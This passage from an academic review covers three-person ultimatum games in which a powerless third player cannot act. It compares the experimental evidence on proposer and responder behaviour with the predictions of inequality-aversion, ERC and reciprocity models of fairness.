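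The smaller sum provides better evidence of goodwill. With that sum, the most profitable proposal in the German games was (60, 20, 0), so a selfish proposer who knew this would have given Z nothing. But across all the games, 47% of students proposed (40, 20, 20), the available division favouring X that was closest to an equal split. They may have overestimated the risk of refusal, but most of them probably did not want to leave Z with nothing.

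In their 2007 paper, Goerg and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximising expected earnings cannot explain the proposals. On average, proposers in the local games thought that most responders would still accept if X kept 96.3 of the 120 points, but they asked for only 63. The conclusion does not quite follow, because an offer that most responders would accept can still carry a large risk of rejection. If 60% of responders accepted, a proposer who asked for 96.3 points would earn about 58 on average, less than someone who asked for 63 and was almost sure of getting it.

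### Why the readers gave more than the students in Tilburg

The newspaper game differed from the Tilburg game in so many ways that the comparison alone cannot identify the cause. The university games help because they share some features with each.

Calling the players brothers probably encouraged equal division, since many families expect brothers to share equally. The instructions in the university games used only the letters X, Y and Z, and 32% of the students playing for the larger sum proposed an equal split, compared with 54.9% of the newspaper readers. Z still did much better in the university games than in Tilburg, so people can be fairly generous to Z without the word "brothers".

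The tiny chance of payment made generosity cheap for the readers. If that chance were one in a thousand, proposing the equal split instead of keeping DM 600 would cost X at most 20 pfennigs on average. The benefit to Z would shrink in the same proportion, but X could still enjoy having made a fair choice. Refusing an unfair offer would also cost little, so the readers may have been more willing to refuse the power coalition than they would be if they were certain to receive the DM 500. In the university games, every student was paid according to the outcome of their group's game, and Z's share was usually a little lower than among the readers. Payment may explain part of this difference, but the students were also younger than many of the readers.

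Self-selection may also help explain the readers' generosity. People who fill in a newspaper's bargaining form may be unusually interested in fairness, and *Die Zeit*'s readers are not a typical cross-section of Germans. But Goerg and colleagues cite the newspaper study as finding no significant difference between decisions inside and outside the laboratory after controlling for age and gender. This makes it less likely that the generosity depended mainly on who replied. Laboratory participants are volunteers too, so the comparison does not fully rule out self-selection.

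Deciding in both roles is a stronger candidate, because the newspaper and university games had it in common and the Tilburg game did not. Proposers in Tilburg never had to think about an offer from the other side. The university students also knew that they might become Z, which may have made Z's position easier to imagine. It gave them no financial reason to be generous, since a proposal counted only if its author became X rather than Z. None of these experiments varied this feature alone, so its effect remains uncertain.

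The limited menus may also have increased what Z received. The Tilburg average with full information was close to (70, 40, 10), a proposal that was not available in the university games. A student who wanted to give Y 40 points and Z 10 had to choose between (80, 40, 0) and (60, 40, 20), and the second was more popular in all three sets of games. Some of the students who chose it might have given Z only 10 points if they could.

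Equal splits can also look more popular when proposers have only a few splits to choose from. Goerg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proposers preferred to keep slightly more than an equal share, but chose equality when the only alternative was much more selfish. In their own games, the smaller sum had no exactly equal split, and many students chose (40, 20, 20) instead. The average share that X kept changed by less than 4 percentage points between the two sums. This is a reason to compare experiments by Z's average share instead of by the number of equal splits.

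The proposers also differed in how much practice they had. Tilburg proposers asked for more as they went on, while the university students decided only once, before seeing any responder's reaction. The university students might also have become less generous with experience, but perhaps not as much as in Tilburg, because their responders refused more often when Z got nothing.

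## What fairness models predict for a player who cannot act

Z's average share ranged from about 4% of the money in Tilburg, when Y could not see it, to about 24% among the newspaper readers. Economists have tried to explain results like these with formal models of fairness, in which a person's utility, or satisfaction, depends on other people's money as well as their own (Fehr and Charness, 2024). In some models people compare payoffs, and in others they respond to how kindly someone has treated them. Z's share is hard to explain with either kind, because Z can neither repay kindness nor punish neglect.

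### Three formulas for caring about other people's money

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. For X in the three-person game, their utility function is

U_X = x − (α/2) × [max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)] − (β/2) × [max(x − y, 0) + max(x − z, 0)].

U_X is X's utility, and x, y and z are the amounts the three players receive. Each "max" term counts a gap only when it runs in one direction, so α measures how much X dislikes being behind and β how much X dislikes being ahead. Dividing by 2, the number of other players, turns the sum of the gaps into an average. Y's function is the same with x and y exchanged. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with α = β = 0 is selfish. X compares x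 with y and with z, but does not care about the gap between y and z.

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, named after equity, reciprocity and competition, use a single comparison instead of two:

U_X = v(x, x/c).

Here c is the total that the three players receive, x/c is X's share of it, and v is a function that can differ from person to person. More money never makes X worse off if the share stays the same. For a given amount of money, X is happiest with a share of one third. If everyone gets nothing, the model treats each player's share as one third, so a refusal makes the shares equal.

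Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, assume that people want to help everyone, and especially whoever has least:

U_X = (1 − λ)x + λ × [δ × min(x, y, z) + (1 − δ)(x + y + z)].

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much X cares about the common good as opposed to X's own money. The weight δ, also between 0 and 1, determines how X measures the common good, which is the smallest of the three payoffs when δ = 1 and their sum when δ = 0.

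### When X would give money to Z unprompted

In a dictator game with one recipient, each point X gives away leaves X with one less and the recipient with one more, so the gap narrows by two. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, this narrowing adds 2β to X's utility when X is ahead. X therefore gives if β is above 1/2.

With three players, and X ahead of both others, a point for Z narrows the gap with Z by two but the gap with Y by only one. The average gap falls by 3/2, so X gives only if 3β/2 is above 1, which means that β must be above 2/3. The algebra is short. If T is the total, then y + z = T − x, and the function becomes

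U_X = x − (β/2)(2x − y − z) = (1 − 3β/2)x + βT/2.

X's utility falls as x rises only if β is above 2/3. Fehr and Schmidt derive the general condition for n players, β > (n − 1)/n, while analysing a market in which several responders compete for one proposer's offer. The threshold rises with n because, in a larger group, a gift to one person does less to reduce X's average lead over the others.

Fehr and Schmidt chose their values of β to match the results of two-person ultimatum games. They assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. Because 0.6 is above 1/2 but below 2/3, 40% of people would share equally with a single recipient, but nobody would give Z anything without a further reason.

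However, equal offers in the two-person game show only that β is above 1/2, not that it is 0.6, and some of those proposers may have a β above 2/3. The y-only rounds in Tilburg suggest that few do, since at most about one proposer in 35 can have shared equally with Z.

The linear formula also predicts that a dictator gives nothing if β is below 1/2 and half if it is above 1/2. About 60% of the dictators studied by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the lead, which would explain small gifts. But this would also make X most uncomfortable about the largest gap. At (75, 40, 5), X is 35 points ahead of Y and 70 ahead of Z, so a proposer of this kind would rather give the next point to Z than to Y. This change therefore makes it harder to explain why proposers in the y-only rounds gave Z almost nothing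 beyond the minimum.

Charness and Rabin's function leads to a different condition. The total is fixed, so the sum of the payoffs does not change when X gives money away. If Z alone has the least, a point for Z costs X (1 − λ) and raises the smallest payoff by one, which is worth λδ. X gives if λδ > 1 − λ, or

λ(1 + δ) > 1.

When δ = 1, X gives only if λ is above 1/2. When δ = 0.5, X gives only if λ is above 2/3, and when δ = 0, X never gives.

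The condition is stricter if Y and Z are tied for the lowest payoff, because X then has to give up two points to raise the minimum by one. X gives only if λ(2 + δ) > 2. At (110, 5, 5), a proposer with λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 gives nothing, because 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, which is less than 2. But if Y already has 40 points, the same proposer gives to Z until all three have 40, because 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, which is more than the required 1.

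Under Charness and Rabin's function, paying Y well makes X more willing to help Z. Proposers in Tilburg paid Y about 40 points and left Z close to the minimum, so few of them can have had such preferences.

In ERC, X may want to give money away but does not care who gets it. Suppose, for example, that X's utility is s − (b/2)(s − 1/3)², where s is X's share of the total and b measures how much X dislikes departing from a third. X's favourite share is then 1/3 + 1/b, provided b is at least 1.5. With b = 4, this is 7/12, or 70 of the 120 points, and X does not care how the other 50 are split between Y and Z.

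### Why Y's veto draws money away from Z

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, X is also indifferent to how the rest is divided between Y and Z, as long as X is ahead of both. The equation above contains x and the total but neither y nor z, so (70, 40, 10) and (70, 25, 25) give X the same utility. Y's veto breaks this tie, because money for Y reduces X's lead as much as money for Z does and also makes a refusal less likely. X therefore has a reason to give Y whatever X is willing to give up.

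Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, X does more to win Y's consent by giving a point to Y than by giving it to Z, even if Y dislikes being ahead of Z. When X has the most and Z the least, moving a point from X to Y raises Y's utility by 1 + α − β/2, while moving it from X to Z raises Y's utility by (α + β)/2. The first amount is larger for every permitted α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, for example, the amounts are 1.7 and 0.8.

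We can also use Fehr and Schmidt's values to predict how much Y would demand. They assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Since β cannot exceed α, there is only one way to combine these values with those for β. The table shows the smallest amount each type would accept out of 120 points, in steps of 5.

| Proportion of people | α | β | Two players | Three players, with Z getting 5 |
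|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30 | 25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 40 | 35 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 55 | 50 |

A selfish proposer who knows these proportions does best by proposing (80, 35, 5). Nine in ten responders accept it, so the proposer earns 72 points on average. Everyone accepts (65, 50, 5), but it earns the proposer only 65. Proposers with β = 0.25 also choose (80, 35, 5), while those with β = 0.6 prefer the safer (65, 50, 5). The average proposal is (74, 41, 5), and responders refuse about 6% of the time.

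This is close to what happened in Tilburg, even though the values come from two-person games. When Y saw only y, the average was about (75, 40, 5), and responders refused about 7% of proposals across the three conditions. The model can thus explain the neglect of Z while assuming that people dislike inequality, many of them enough to share equally with a single recipient. It does not explain the extra 5 points that Z received when Y could see z, because no proposer in the model would choose to give them.

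The model's predictions are much less accurate when Y saw only z. None of these proposers would give Y more than 5 points if Y could not see the amount. A responder who expected this would get a utility of 5 − 52.5α from accepting, so the 70% of people with an α of 0.5 or more should refuse. Responders in Tilburg refused only 23 of 180 such proposals, or 13%. Optimism does not explain this well, since they saw the full division after every round, and even a responder who expected 15 points should refuse if α is 0.5 or more. People seem to refuse a low amount much more readily when they can see it than when they have to infer it.

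The veto can hurt Z in another way if Y is strong enough to get as much as X. At (55, 55, 10), giving Z a point would put X behind Y. This would lower X's utility by 1 + α/2 and raise it by only β, which is less than 1. No proposer in Fehr and Schmidt's model would do this, however much they disliked being ahead of Z. To give Z more without falling behind Y, X would have to take points from Y too, and Y can refuse.

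None of these formulas includes a change in X's sense of responsibility. Charness and Rabin noticed that players in their experiments seemed to become more self-interested merely because someone else was involved in the decision. They suggest, as a possible but untested explanation, that people feel less need to be generous when they are not fully responsible for the result. In the three-person game, X can tell themselves that Y agreed to the division, an excuse that a dictator lacks.

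### Caring only about one's own share

Bolton and Ockenfels (1998) applied ERC to the Tilburg game in *Strategy and Equity*. As Kagel and Wolfe summarise their argument, an offer of 35% is well below an equal share in a two-person game, which is a half, but slightly above an equal share among three players, which is a third. This explains why a third of the money was enough to satisfy responders in Tilburg.

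ERC also explains why nobody refused on Z's behalf. Y accepts if v(y, y/120) is at least v(0, 1/3), and neither expression includes z. X can therefore cut z without affecting Y's decision. X also loses no utility by giving the rest to Y instead of Z, because X's own share stays the same.

Bolton and Ockenfels consider the Tilburg results strong support for their model. The results fit it, but they do not rule out Fehr and Schmidt's model. As Kagel and Wolfe point out, Fehr and Schmidt's responders would also accept these proposals if they received a fairly large amount themselves and did not much mind being ahead of Z. In the calculation above, for example, the type with α = 1 and β = 0.6 accepts 35 points when Z gets 5. Z's share was so low in nearly every proposal Y could see in full that the Tilburg results reveal little about whether Y would react to a different z.

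Charness and Rabin designed a simpler test. One player chose between 575 for everyone and a division that gave the chooser 600 and the other two players unequal amounts averaging 600. The chooser's share was a third in both cases. Under every version of ERC, people care only about their own money and their own share, so the chooser should take the extra 25. But 54% chose the equal division, giving up 25 to change how the rest was divided.

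The sacrifice was small, at about 4% of the chooser's payoff, and the chooser did not need anyone's consent. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people ignore how money is distributed among others. Some choosers may have minded having less than one of the others, and some may have wanted to help the person with the least. Fehr and Schmidt's function includes the first motive, along with discomfort at being ahead of someone, and Charness and Rabin's includes the second, so the result does not favor either one.

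The two pairs of economists also disagree about equal splits. In ERC, a tiny departure from an equal share causes almost no discomfort, so a dictator who wants more money will always keep slightly more than a third. Fehr and Schmidt object that many people divide money exactly equally. Most of the newspaper readers did, although the rules did not let them keep just a little extra.

### The responder who turns down 500 marks

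The newspaper game is a better test of the responder's motives. About a third of the readers refused the power coalition, (600, 500, 100). If Y accepts, Fehr and Schmidt's function gives

U_Y = 500 − (α/2)(600 − 500) − (β/2)(500 − 100) = 500 − 50α − 200β.

If Y refuses, everyone gets nothing and Y's utility is zero, so Y refuses only if 50α + 200β is above 500. That requires an α above 6 even at β = 1, the top of the range, and above 7.6 at β = 0.6. The most inequality-averse type in Fehr and Schmidt's table, with α = 4 and β = 0.6, would get a utility of 180 from accepting, so nobody in their population should refuse.

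The model still fails if Y compares its payoff only with X's. Accepting then gives Y a utility of 500 − 100α, so Y rejects only if α is above 5.

The tiny chance of payment does not solve the problem either. If a reader has one chance in a thousand of being paid, the expected utility of accepting shrinks to a thousandth but remains positive. The same is true in the other two models, because the chance of payment applies equally to accepting and refusing. The low chance can matter only if the reader gets some satisfaction from the act of refusing, whether or not anyone is paid. That is plausible for people filling in a newspaper form, but none of the three formulas includes this motive.

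ERC can allow for the refusals, since DM 500 is about 42% of the total and a reader might dislike having more than a third, but that dislike alone would have to make the reader prefer nothing to DM 500. A more serious problem for ERC is that, for the same y, readers accepted most often when z was near an equal share. With y and the total fixed, ERC predicts the same answer whatever Z gets, so a reader offered DM 500 should respond the same way to (600, 500, 100) and (350, 500, 350).

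Fehr and Schmidt's function does better on this point. If y stays the same, moving money from X to Z raises Y's utility as long as X has more than Y and Z has less. Once Z has more than Y and X has less, moving more to Z lowers it. In between, Y's utility does not change. The function therefore predicts fewer refusals for moderate values of z than for extreme ones, as the newspaper found, but it greatly underestimates how many people would turn down the power coalition.

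University students in Jena and Bonn refused an offer of 40 points for Y and nothing for Z more often than an offer of 20 points for each, although X kept the same amount. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, the first offer is better for Y by 20 + 10α − 20β, whether the total was 80 or 120 points. The difference is positive for every permitted α and β, so no mixture of their types could refuse the first offer more often. At least some responders seem to have cared about Z for reasons beyond their own discomfort at being ahead.

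Charness and Rabin's function is based mainly on that kind of concern, but without further assumptions it predicts no refusals. Refusing leaves all three players with zero, so accepting (600, 500, 100) increases Y's own money, the smallest payoff and the total.

The risk of refusal can also lead X to choose an equal split when X would otherwise prefer not to. At the readers' acceptance rates, the power coalition gives an X with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences an average utility of 389.4 − 194.7β, while the equal split gives 386.8. X therefore prefers the equal split if β is above about 0.013. Without the risk of refusal, β would have to be above 2/3.

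### Kindness from someone who never acts

The formulas so far depend only on how much money each person gets. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, define such preferences generally as those that stay the same when the other players swap payoffs. Y must therefore find the divisions (600, 500, 100) and (100, 500, 600) equally attractive, even though X took money in the first and gave it away in the second.

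Reciprocity models drop this requirement. Rabin writes in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* that people want to help those who treat them well and harm those who treat them badly. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, distinguish this from doing favours in the hope of future rewards. A reciprocal person will pay to reward or punish someone they will never meet again.

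Several experiments suggest that people have such motives. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle describe one in which the proposer offered 2 out of 10. Responders refused much more often if the proposer could have offered 5 than if the only alternative was to offer nothing. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Blount in which responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer than when a random device had. Some still refused unequal offers from the device, so dislike of inequality also played a part.

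Charness and Rabin found a similar difference when players could either take 200 and give another person 800, or leave both with nothing. None of 36 players left both with nothing when the other person had made no decision, but six of 58 did when the other person had passed up an equal division. Even then, a smaller share of players paid to punish than in most ultimatum experiments.

To see what this means for Z, suppose in simplified form that Y's utility is

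U_Y = y + k_X × x + k_Z × z.

Here k_X is positive if X has been kind to Y and negative if X has been unkind, and k_Z depends on Z's behaviour in the same way. Z has no decision to make, so Z cannot have been kind or unkind, and k_Z is zero. Y will therefore not spend money to help or hurt Z, and X has no reason to reward Z. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle likewise note that, in their own games, the third party's payoff drops out of both the proposer's and the responder's utility.

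A pure reciprocity model predicts that X will neglect Z even if X is not selfish. X could be extremely generous to people who treat X well and still give Z nothing, and no parameter value would make X give to Z for Z's own sake. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, Z gets little because β is usually too low and giving to Y is a better use of the money, but a proposer with a high enough β would still share with Z.

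Pure reciprocity also explains the newspaper refusals poorly. With k_Z at zero, Y refuses only if k_X is below −y/x. For the power coalition this is −500/600, so Y would have to value each mark taken from X at more than 83 pfennigs. It would be strange for Y to be that angry at someone who had just offered Y more than an equal share. Y could feel cheated only by ignoring Z and expecting half of the DM 1,100 that X and Y were dividing, and even then the shortfall would be only DM 50.

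Under a broader kind of reciprocity, Y may respond to how X treats Z. In Charness and Rabin's full model, people judge others by how much weight their choices place on everyone's welfare, and not only by how those choices affect the person judging. Suppose that δ = 1, so that the common good means the smallest payoff, and that X expects Y to accept either proposal. Choosing the power coalition over an equal split then gains X DM 200 and lowers the smallest payoff by DM 300. Only someone whose weight on the common good, λ, is below 0.4 would do that. If Y thinks a decent person should have a λ of at least 0.5, X falls short, so Y cares less about X's payoff and may even want to reduce it.

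One of Charness and Rabin's three-person games shows how strong this reaction can be. One player made a greedy first move. A third player, who received 400 regardless, then decided which of the other two would get 1,200 and which would get 100 or 200. In two versions of the game, 83% of the deciding players gave the low amount to the greedy player. But punishing the greedy player also meant giving the other one 1,200, and it cost the decider nothing.

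Y faces a harder choice in the newspaper game. Refusing the power coalition punishes X for neglecting Z, but it costs Y DM 500 and Z DM 100, even though Z has done nothing to lose Y's sympathy.

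## Whether responders use their veto for the third player

In the standard game, a refusal can punish X for neglecting Z, but it cannot help Z, because it takes Z's money too.

This makes it hard to judge from refusals how much responders care about Z. A responder who wants Z to have as much money as possible will accept every proposal the rules allow, just as a selfish one would. Experienced responders in Tilburg never refused purely for Z's sake, but they may still have cared about Z.

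The veto can protect Z only by influencing what X proposes. If X expects Y to refuse (65, 50, 5) but accept (50, 45, 25), X has a selfish reason to give Z 25 points. X would expect that refusal only from a responder willing to hurt Z to punish X. A responder who cared only about Z's income would protect Z poorly, because X could count on them to accept any proposal.

Experimenters can separate the possible motives by changing what a refusal does to Z's money. The table shows which way each motive pushes Y.

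| Y's motive | Refusal takes Z's money | Refusal leaves Z's money alone | Refusal gives Z extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for Z's income | Accept | No effect | Refuse |
| Envy of Z | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Anger at X | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Envy favours accepting in the last two columns because a refusal would leave Y with nothing while Z still had money.

### Offers that are unfair only to Z

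In *Do we care about the powerless third?*, Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues (2012) at the University of Vienna kept the standard rule and varied which players got a poor share. They analysed the decisions of 16 students, who each answered 162 proposals for dividing €12 or €15 while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In the offers analysed, a fair share was a third of the money and an unfair share was less than 15%. The third player did not exist, but the experimenters told the students that another participant was sitting in a different laboratory, and excluded two students who had not believed it.

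The students accepted equal splits far more often than any other offer. They refused offers unfair only to Z quite often, though less often than offers unfair to Y. The differences in refusal rates between the unfair offers were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with 16 people the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

Responders who refuse offers unfair only to Z may be objecting to Z's treatment but, as with the newspaper readers, they may also be objecting to X's greed. An equal split gives X a third of the money, while an offer unfair only to Z gives X more than half.

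Alexopoulos and colleagues recorded brain activity to capture Y's first reaction to an offer. They measured the medial frontal negativity, a dip in electrical activity about 300 milliseconds after a person sees an outcome. The dip is usually larger when the outcome is worse than expected. In this study, it was larger when Y's own share was unfair, but Z's share made no detectable difference.

They conclude that people's first reaction to inequality is mainly about themselves, and that concern for others comes with later thought. The recordings partly support the first claim, although with such a small group they could have missed a weak reaction to Z's share. The second claim rests on the refusals, which greed can also explain. A later brain signal they examined did not respond to either player's share.

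The students might have reacted differently to someone they had met. For a second experiment, reported in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), the researchers invited students in pairs, let them introduce themselves, and randomly made one Y and the other Z. The two sat about 1.2 metres apart, without eye contact, while the researchers recorded the brain activity of both. Other students had made half of the 324 proposals, and a computer had generated the rest. The table gives the median refusal rates of the 16 responders in the analysis.

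| Y's share | Z's share | Human proposer | Computer proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 0% | 0% |
| Fair | Unfair | 48% | 33% |
| Unfair | Fair | 67% | 71% |
| Unfair | Unfair | 100% | 98% |

The median responder thus turned down nearly half of the human offers that gave Y a third of the money and Z very little. Refusal rates for the middle half of responders ranged from 3% to 76%. In Tilburg, nobody had refused an offer of a third or more. One reason may be that refusing cost Y very little in Vienna. The researchers paid the students for only four randomly chosen trials, so turning down €4 cost Y about 5 cents on average.

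Responders refused 47% of the computer's offers overall, against 48% of the human offers. Anger at a greedy person cannot explain why they refused the computer's offers. For offers unfair only to Z, the median refusal rate was 15 percentage points lower with the computer, which would make sense if some responders wanted to punish a person for neglecting Z. But individuals differed so much that this gap could easily be chance. Responders also saw human and computer offers mixed in the same blocks, and some may have used one rule for both.

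When Y's own share was unfair, the median responder refused every human offer that was also unfair to Z, but only two thirds of those that gave Z a fair share. Envy of Z would have produced the opposite pattern. Concern for Z could explain it, because refusing the offers that were fair to Z would have cost Z a third of the money. Anger at X could also explain it, because X kept more than 70% when both shares were unfair and at most two thirds when only Y's was.

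Y's early brain response was strongest when both Y and Z received unfair shares. When Y's share was fair, Z's share again made no detectable difference. The researchers attribute the change from 2012 to the presence of a real person, which may have created a feeling of "we". But the second experiment also had twice as many proposals and a computer proposer, and none of its participants played with an absent Z for comparison.

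Responders who said they would feel guilty about benefiting from injustice reacted more strongly to offers that were unfair only to Z. This was the only one of eight correlations among responders to reach significance, so it may be a coincidence. A study by Fetchenhauer and Huang, cited in Abrahamczik's *Variation of social context in a bargaining game* (2010), offers some support. People who were more sensitive to injustice against others were less willing to accept offers that were unfair to the dummy player, and this sensitivity explained 11% of the variation. Some people may therefore refuse because of how X treats Z, even though Z loses out too.

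The Z players showed no sign of similar sympathy for Y. When Z's own share was fair, Z's brain response suggested that Z saw an unfair share for Y as good news. The researchers think spite could explain this. They also suggest that Z expected to receive less than Y and was pleasantly surprised.

### When Y and Z take turns

In his University of Vienna thesis, Abrahamczik mainly studied what happens when Z gains some power. Participants first answered 120 proposals as Y. They then answered 120 more as Y, alternating with 120 rounds in which they were Z and their partner decided. The partner was simulated but presented as a student called Julia. Abrahamczik analysed data from 19 of the 30 participants and excluded the others, mainly because of poor brain recordings.

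The table shows how often they refused as Y. It lists the divisions of €12, and the offers for €15 and €18 followed the same pattern.

| Division (X, Y, Z) | Always Y | Alternating between Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 1% | 1% |
| (7, 4, 1) | 15% | 9% |
| (7, 1, 4) | 82% | 69% |
| (10, 1, 1) | 96% | 97% |

Acceptance of offers such as (7, 1, 4), which were unfair to Y but fair to Z, rose from 17.5% to 31% once the players took turns. Abrahamczik sees this as support for Güth and van Damme's view that people apply fairness norms only to those with strategic influence. Accepting can earn a player more if the other player also accepts, because two partners who both accept such offers each receive €1 as Y and €4 as Z, while two who refuse them get nothing. Accepting would then be cooperation with someone who can return the favour, unlike a player who is always Z.

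But the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the alternating rounds always came second, so practice could have caused it. Responders also became more willing to accept (7, 4, 1), although that offer neglects Z. Perhaps they just grew less willing to turn down money. A second group that stayed in the role of Y throughout would have shown how much acceptance rises with practice alone.

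The 15% refusal rate for offers such as (7, 4, 1) is far below the 48% median when Z sat in the same room. This could mean that people object more to the neglect of someone they have met, but both groups were small, and this compares an average with a median.

### Refusals that leave Z's money alone

In *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, Pfister and Böhm (2012) gave Y two ways to refuse. Y could take away X's money and let Z keep theirs, or take away Z's money and let X keep theirs. Y got nothing in either case, so a responder angry about Z's treatment could punish X without hurting Z.

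In Pfister and Böhm's first experiment, 127 students responded to six scenarios in which X had €100 to divide. Y's share was €1 or €20, and Z's was €1, €20 or €40. The percentages below come from the counts they report.

| Scenarios | Accepted | Refused against X | Refused against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y gets €1 | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| Y gets €20 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Z gets €1 | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Z gets €20 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
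| Z gets €40 | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| All | 46% | 50% | 4% |

Y's own share mattered most, but Z's share also made a difference. Responders punished X in 59% of cases when Z got €1 and in 46% when Z got €20. X also kept €19 more when Z got €1, so responders may again have been reacting to X's greed. However, raising Z's share from €20 to €40 took another €20 from X and barely changed how often responders punished X. If only greed mattered, the rate should have fallen again. Some responders may have objected specifically to leaving Z with almost nothing. Others may have resented X for giving Z €40 when Y got less, which would have kept the rate up in those scenarios.

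Responders punished Z in only 29 of 762 decisions, and no more often when Z got €40 than when Z got €1. This is limited evidence that envy of Z is weak, because the design gave envious responders little reason to punish Z. Taking Z's money meant letting X keep theirs, and X had more than Z in five of the six scenarios and the same amount in the other. The responders were also students who answered scenarios for course credit, so refusing may have been easier for them than for people who would be giving up €20 of their own.

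A second experiment looked at the feelings behind these choices. Low offers made responders angry, which led them to punish X. They felt envious when Z received more than they did, but envy did not lead them to refuse. Pfister and Böhm conclude that people consider anger, but not envy, an acceptable reason to act. A simpler explanation is that an envious responder could hurt Z only by letting X go unpunished.

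Responders generally felt better after refusing, which helps explain why people refuse offers even when nobody gains money. It also suggests that refusing an offer over Z's treatment may improve Y's mood more than it helps Z.

### Refusals that pay Z

If Y cares about Z's income, Y should refuse more often when a refusal gives Z money. Kagel and Wolfe tested this in a game where X proposed how much of $15 to give each of two other players. A random draw then picked one of them to be Y, who could accept or refuse, and the other became Z. If Y refused, X and Y got nothing, and Z received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners and were paid for one of them.

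The $12 prize gave Y a cheap way to help Z. If X proposed to keep $7 and give Y and Z $4 each, Y could give up $4 by refusing, which would raise Z's income by $8 and leave X with nothing. An envious responder would rather accept, since refusing would put Y $12 behind Z, whereas accepting would put Y only $3 behind X.

| Offer to Y | No prize | $1 prize | $3 prize | $12 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
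| Below $2.25 | 82% (18 of 22) | 75% (9 of 12) | 91% (10 of 11) | 77% (20 of 26) |
| About $3 | 47% (7 of 15) | 21% (3 of 14) | 23% (7 of 31) | 28% (15 of 53) |
| About $4 | 23% (6 of 26) | 11% (1 of 9) | 5% (1 of 22) | 10% (6 of 58) |
| About $5 | 1% (1 of 93) | 0% (0 of 41) | 3% (1 of 40) | 0% (0 of 40) |
| All offers | 21% | 15% | 18% | 22% |

The prize made little difference to the overall refusal rate. Kagel and Wolfe's main test used the 193 offers in the $12 session where Y would have been further behind Z after refusing than behind X after accepting. Responders refused 20% of them, compared with 21% of all offers in the session without a prize. Strong envy of Z should have eliminated these refusals, and strong concern for Z should have made them more common.

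The overall rates don't account for differences in the offers. Proposers kept about $7.50 on average in the $12 session and about $6.70 in the session without a prize, so responders in the $12 session had more reason to refuse. At offers of about $3 or $4, responders refused less often when there was a prize. This might be a sign of envy, but the numbers are small. In a regression that controlled for offer size, the combined effect of the prizes on acceptance was significant only at the 10% level, and the $12 prize had the weakest effect.

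The game with two active responders provides clearer evidence that responders compare their payoffs with another player's. Riedl and Výrašteková found that responders were more likely to refuse an offer if refusing did not worsen their position relative to the other responder. But about half of the responders considered only their own payoff.

The average refusal rates could also hide opposing reactions. Some people may have refused offers more often in order to help Z, while others refused less often out of envy. Each person in Kagel and Wolfe's experiment faced only one size of prize, so the results cannot show whether this happened.

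The experiment also revealed little about whether Y objects to the neglect of Z. X did not know who would have the veto, and 71% of proposals gave the other two players the same amount, so Z was usually no worse off than Y. Z had also lost the veto by chance.

In another session, a refusal cost Z $10 of a starting balance of $15. The instructions described this as a loss, in the hope that responders would be more reluctant to harm an innocent person than to give one a prize. Responders refused 14% of offers, slightly less than in any earlier session, but the difference was not significant after controlling for the size of the offer. With only 21 participants, the session could have missed a moderate reluctance to harm Z. Strong concern for Z is still unlikely, because a refusal took far more from Z than it did in Tilburg.

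Kagel and Wolfe suggest that responders may see the decision as a matter between themselves and X. They also consider that people may treat inequality that X deliberately created differently from inequality that is a side effect of their own refusal. Under either explanation, Y can punish X without giving much thought to Z.

### Whether it matters who gets the money

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle tested how much responders care about who benefits from a refusal. In three of their games, the proposer divided $10 between himself or herself and the responder, and the third player received nothing if the responder accepted. If the responder refused, the proposer and responder got nothing, and the third player received a rejection payoff of $0, $5 or $10. In three other games, the proposer divided the $10 between the responder and the third player, and received the rejection payoff if the responder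 refused. Each of the 90 participants kept the same role throughout and played each game five times.

Suppose the rejection payoff is $10 and X offers Y $1. The table shows what Y can choose.

| Who receives the rejection payoff | If Y accepts (X, Y, Z) | If Y refuses (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Z | (9, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 10) |
| X | (0, 1, 9) | (10, 0, 0) |

The responder, Y, faces the same amounts in both games, but X and Z are swapped. Responders refused low offers significantly more often when Z would receive the payoff from a refusal. Anger at X and concern for Z can each explain this. In that game, a refusal punishes X and gives Z $10, while in the other it rewards X and takes $9 from Z.

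Raising Z's payoff from $0 to $10 did not make responders refuse more often, even though they could now get Z $10 by giving up as little as $1. Of the two explanations, anger at X fits this result better, because X loses the same amount whatever Z receives.

Responders refused more often when Z would receive $5 than when Z would receive $0 or $10. Some may have been willing to help Z but not to hand over the entire sum. However, participants always played the $10 version first, then the $0 version and finally the $5 version, so the increase may have come from experience. Kagel and Wolfe had found no such increase with prizes of $1 or $3.

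When X stood to gain from a refusal, many proposers apparently tried to provoke one. They offered Y only $1 in 56% of cases when X's rejection payoff was $10 and in 64% when it was $5, compared with 19% when it was zero. Responders rarely refused the $1, and when they accepted it, Z received $9. Z did very well in these rounds, but probably because Y did not want to reward X.

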